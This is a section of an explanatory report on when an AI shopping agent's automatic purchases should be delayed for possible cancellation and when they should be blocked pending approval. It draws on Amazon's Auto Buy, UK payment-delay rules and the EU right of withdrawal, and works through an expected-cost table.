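Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) describes a UK rule that lets a bank delay a payment while it decides whether to go ahead, so the customer's silence doesn't decide the outcome. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the first day after the order, and it can then wait up to three more days. The FCA notes that banks don't have to use this power. A wallet could also use the wait for slower checks, such as whether a shop's other customers have received their goods.

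### Amazon's Auto Buy

Amazon's shopping agent has a feature, Auto Buy, that places an order and then lets the user cancel it. For example, a user can ask the agent to buy a pair of headphones when the price falls by 30%, then tick a box to authorise the purchase. The agent checks the price every 30 minutes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*. When the price reaches the target, Amazon places the order with the user's default card and address and notifies the user. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* reported that the fine print gave users 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. Amazon renamed the agent Alexa for Shopping in May and still offered the feature in November (Amazon, 2026).

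This window follows every automatic purchase, even when nothing about it is unusual. It is most useful when an instruction is out of date. Requests stay active for up to six months, and in that time the user may have bought headphones elsewhere. The shop, item and price would still match the original instruction, so neither a novelty trigger, an anomaly trigger nor a cart comparison would detect the problem.

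Users of Slickdeals, a forum for bargain hunters, report that each request covers one unit of one item and that a user can have up to 200 active requests. Many of these requests could go through on the same day during a big sale. A rolling total across all requests would detect this, and the wallet could then block further orders until the user confirmed them.

Amazon also offers the opposite default, in which nothing is bought unless the customer acts. Its Scheduled Actions can fill a cart, but the customer reviews it before checkout, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

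People seem to value a chance to change their minds. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* lists the ability to override, cancel or reverse an AI's actions among consumers' three main conditions for trusting agents. The survey doesn't test whether a cancellation window would make more people willing to let an agent buy on its own.

### Purchases that can't wait

Fewer users see the message in time when the window is short. If 60% read a message within an hour and 90% within a day, extending the window from one hour to 24 would raise the share of bad purchases stopped from 42% to 63%. An agent may also shop at 3 a.m., when a one-hour window would close before most users woke up. A wallet could avoid this by counting only the user's waking hours.

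For some purchases, any useful window is too long:

- **Scarce tickets.** Suppose a ticket seller reserves seats for ten minutes and 20% of users read the message in that time. A delay would stop only 14% of bad purchases, while a block would lose 80% of the tickets users wanted. It's better to ask before the sale starts, so that the user can approve a maximum price and a choice of seats.
- **Changing fares.** A flight may cost more when the window closes. The wallet has to compare the new fare with the one the user saw, and start again if the increase is too large. Booking at once works better if cancellation is free. US rules have long required airlines to hold a quoted fare or allow a free cancellation for 24 hours, provided the customer books at least a week before departure.
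- **Instant transfers.** A cancellation window that starts after the payment is nearly worthless, because the recipient can move the money at once. Gan notes that Singapore's banks try to recall fraudulent transfers but don't always succeed. The wallet has to wait before sending the money, which removes the speed that made the transfer attractive.
- **Digital goods.** A thief can spend a gift card code within seconds of receiving it. Waiting before payment solves this, but a user who wants to watch a film tonight won't accept a 24-hour delay.

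A "buy now" button helps in the last two cases if the user is available. Pressing it turns the delay into an ordinary approval.

### Refunds and the EU right of withdrawal

If the user cancels before payment, the money never leaves the account and there is nothing to send back. After payment, a refund depends on the seller. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, people who buy goods online from a business usually have 14 days after delivery to withdraw without giving a reason. The seller then has 14 days to refund them, but may wait until the goods arrive or the buyer proves they have been sent. The buyer usually pays the return postage.

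Suppose the agent orders the wrong $140 headphones. Cancelling during the delay costs the user nothing. Returning them might cost $10 in postage, and the user could wait several weeks for the $140 refund. With a loss of $10 instead of $80, the break-even cost of a lapsed purchase falls from about $2.70 to 33 cents, so a delay is almost always better than a block.

The right of withdrawal fails for the same kinds of purchase as a delay. It doesn't cover flights, or hotel rooms and event tickets for fixed dates. Buyers can also lose it for digital content by agreeing to immediate access. A scam shop can ignore the law, so the right helps mainly when the agent makes a mistake at an honest shop.

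### Which triggers should delay and which should block

The formula can help a wallet choose. The table applies it to five purchases, using invented values for the chance that each is bad, the loss if a bad purchase goes through, and the cost to the user if a wanted purchase lapses. The last two columns show the expected cost when the user doesn't read the message.

| Purchase and trigger | Chance it is bad | Loss if bad | Cost of a lapse | Expected cost with a delay | Expected cost with a block |
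|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 of groceries from the usual shop (unusual amount) | 5% | $60 | $15 | **$3.00** | $14.25 |
| $140 headphones from a new shop with a good delivery record and free returns (new merchant) | 2% | $15 | $5 | **$0.30** | $4.90 |
| $60 headphones from a new shop with no record (new merchant) | 30% | $60 | $5 | $18.00 | **$3.50** |
| $61 of groceries including an unrequested membership (new recurring charge) | 80% | $118 | $15 | $94.40 | **$3.00** |
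| $200 of gift cards that the user didn't ask for (changed cart) | 50% | $200 | $10 | $100.00 | **$5.00** |

The type of trigger isn't enough to decide between delaying a purchase and blocking it, since a new shop can justify either. A delay suits purchases from shops that are new to the user but have a good record, and unusual amounts at familiar shops, as long as the user can return the goods. A block suits unrated shops, unrequested subscriptions, gift cards and new delivery addresses, where a bad purchase is more likely or the money is harder to recover. An unusually large purchase that the user can't return also needs a block, even at a familiar shop.

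If the user hasn't opened the message, the wallet can send a reminder halfway through the window. If half of the remaining 40% of users then read it, the delay would stop 56% of bad purchases instead of 42%. For an expensive order, the wallet could also extend the wait until the user opens the message.

A purchase that exceeds a fixed threshold the user has chosen should always wait for their approval. Someone who sets a $100 approval limit has asked the agent not to spend more without permission, and leaving a notification unread doesn't count as permission.
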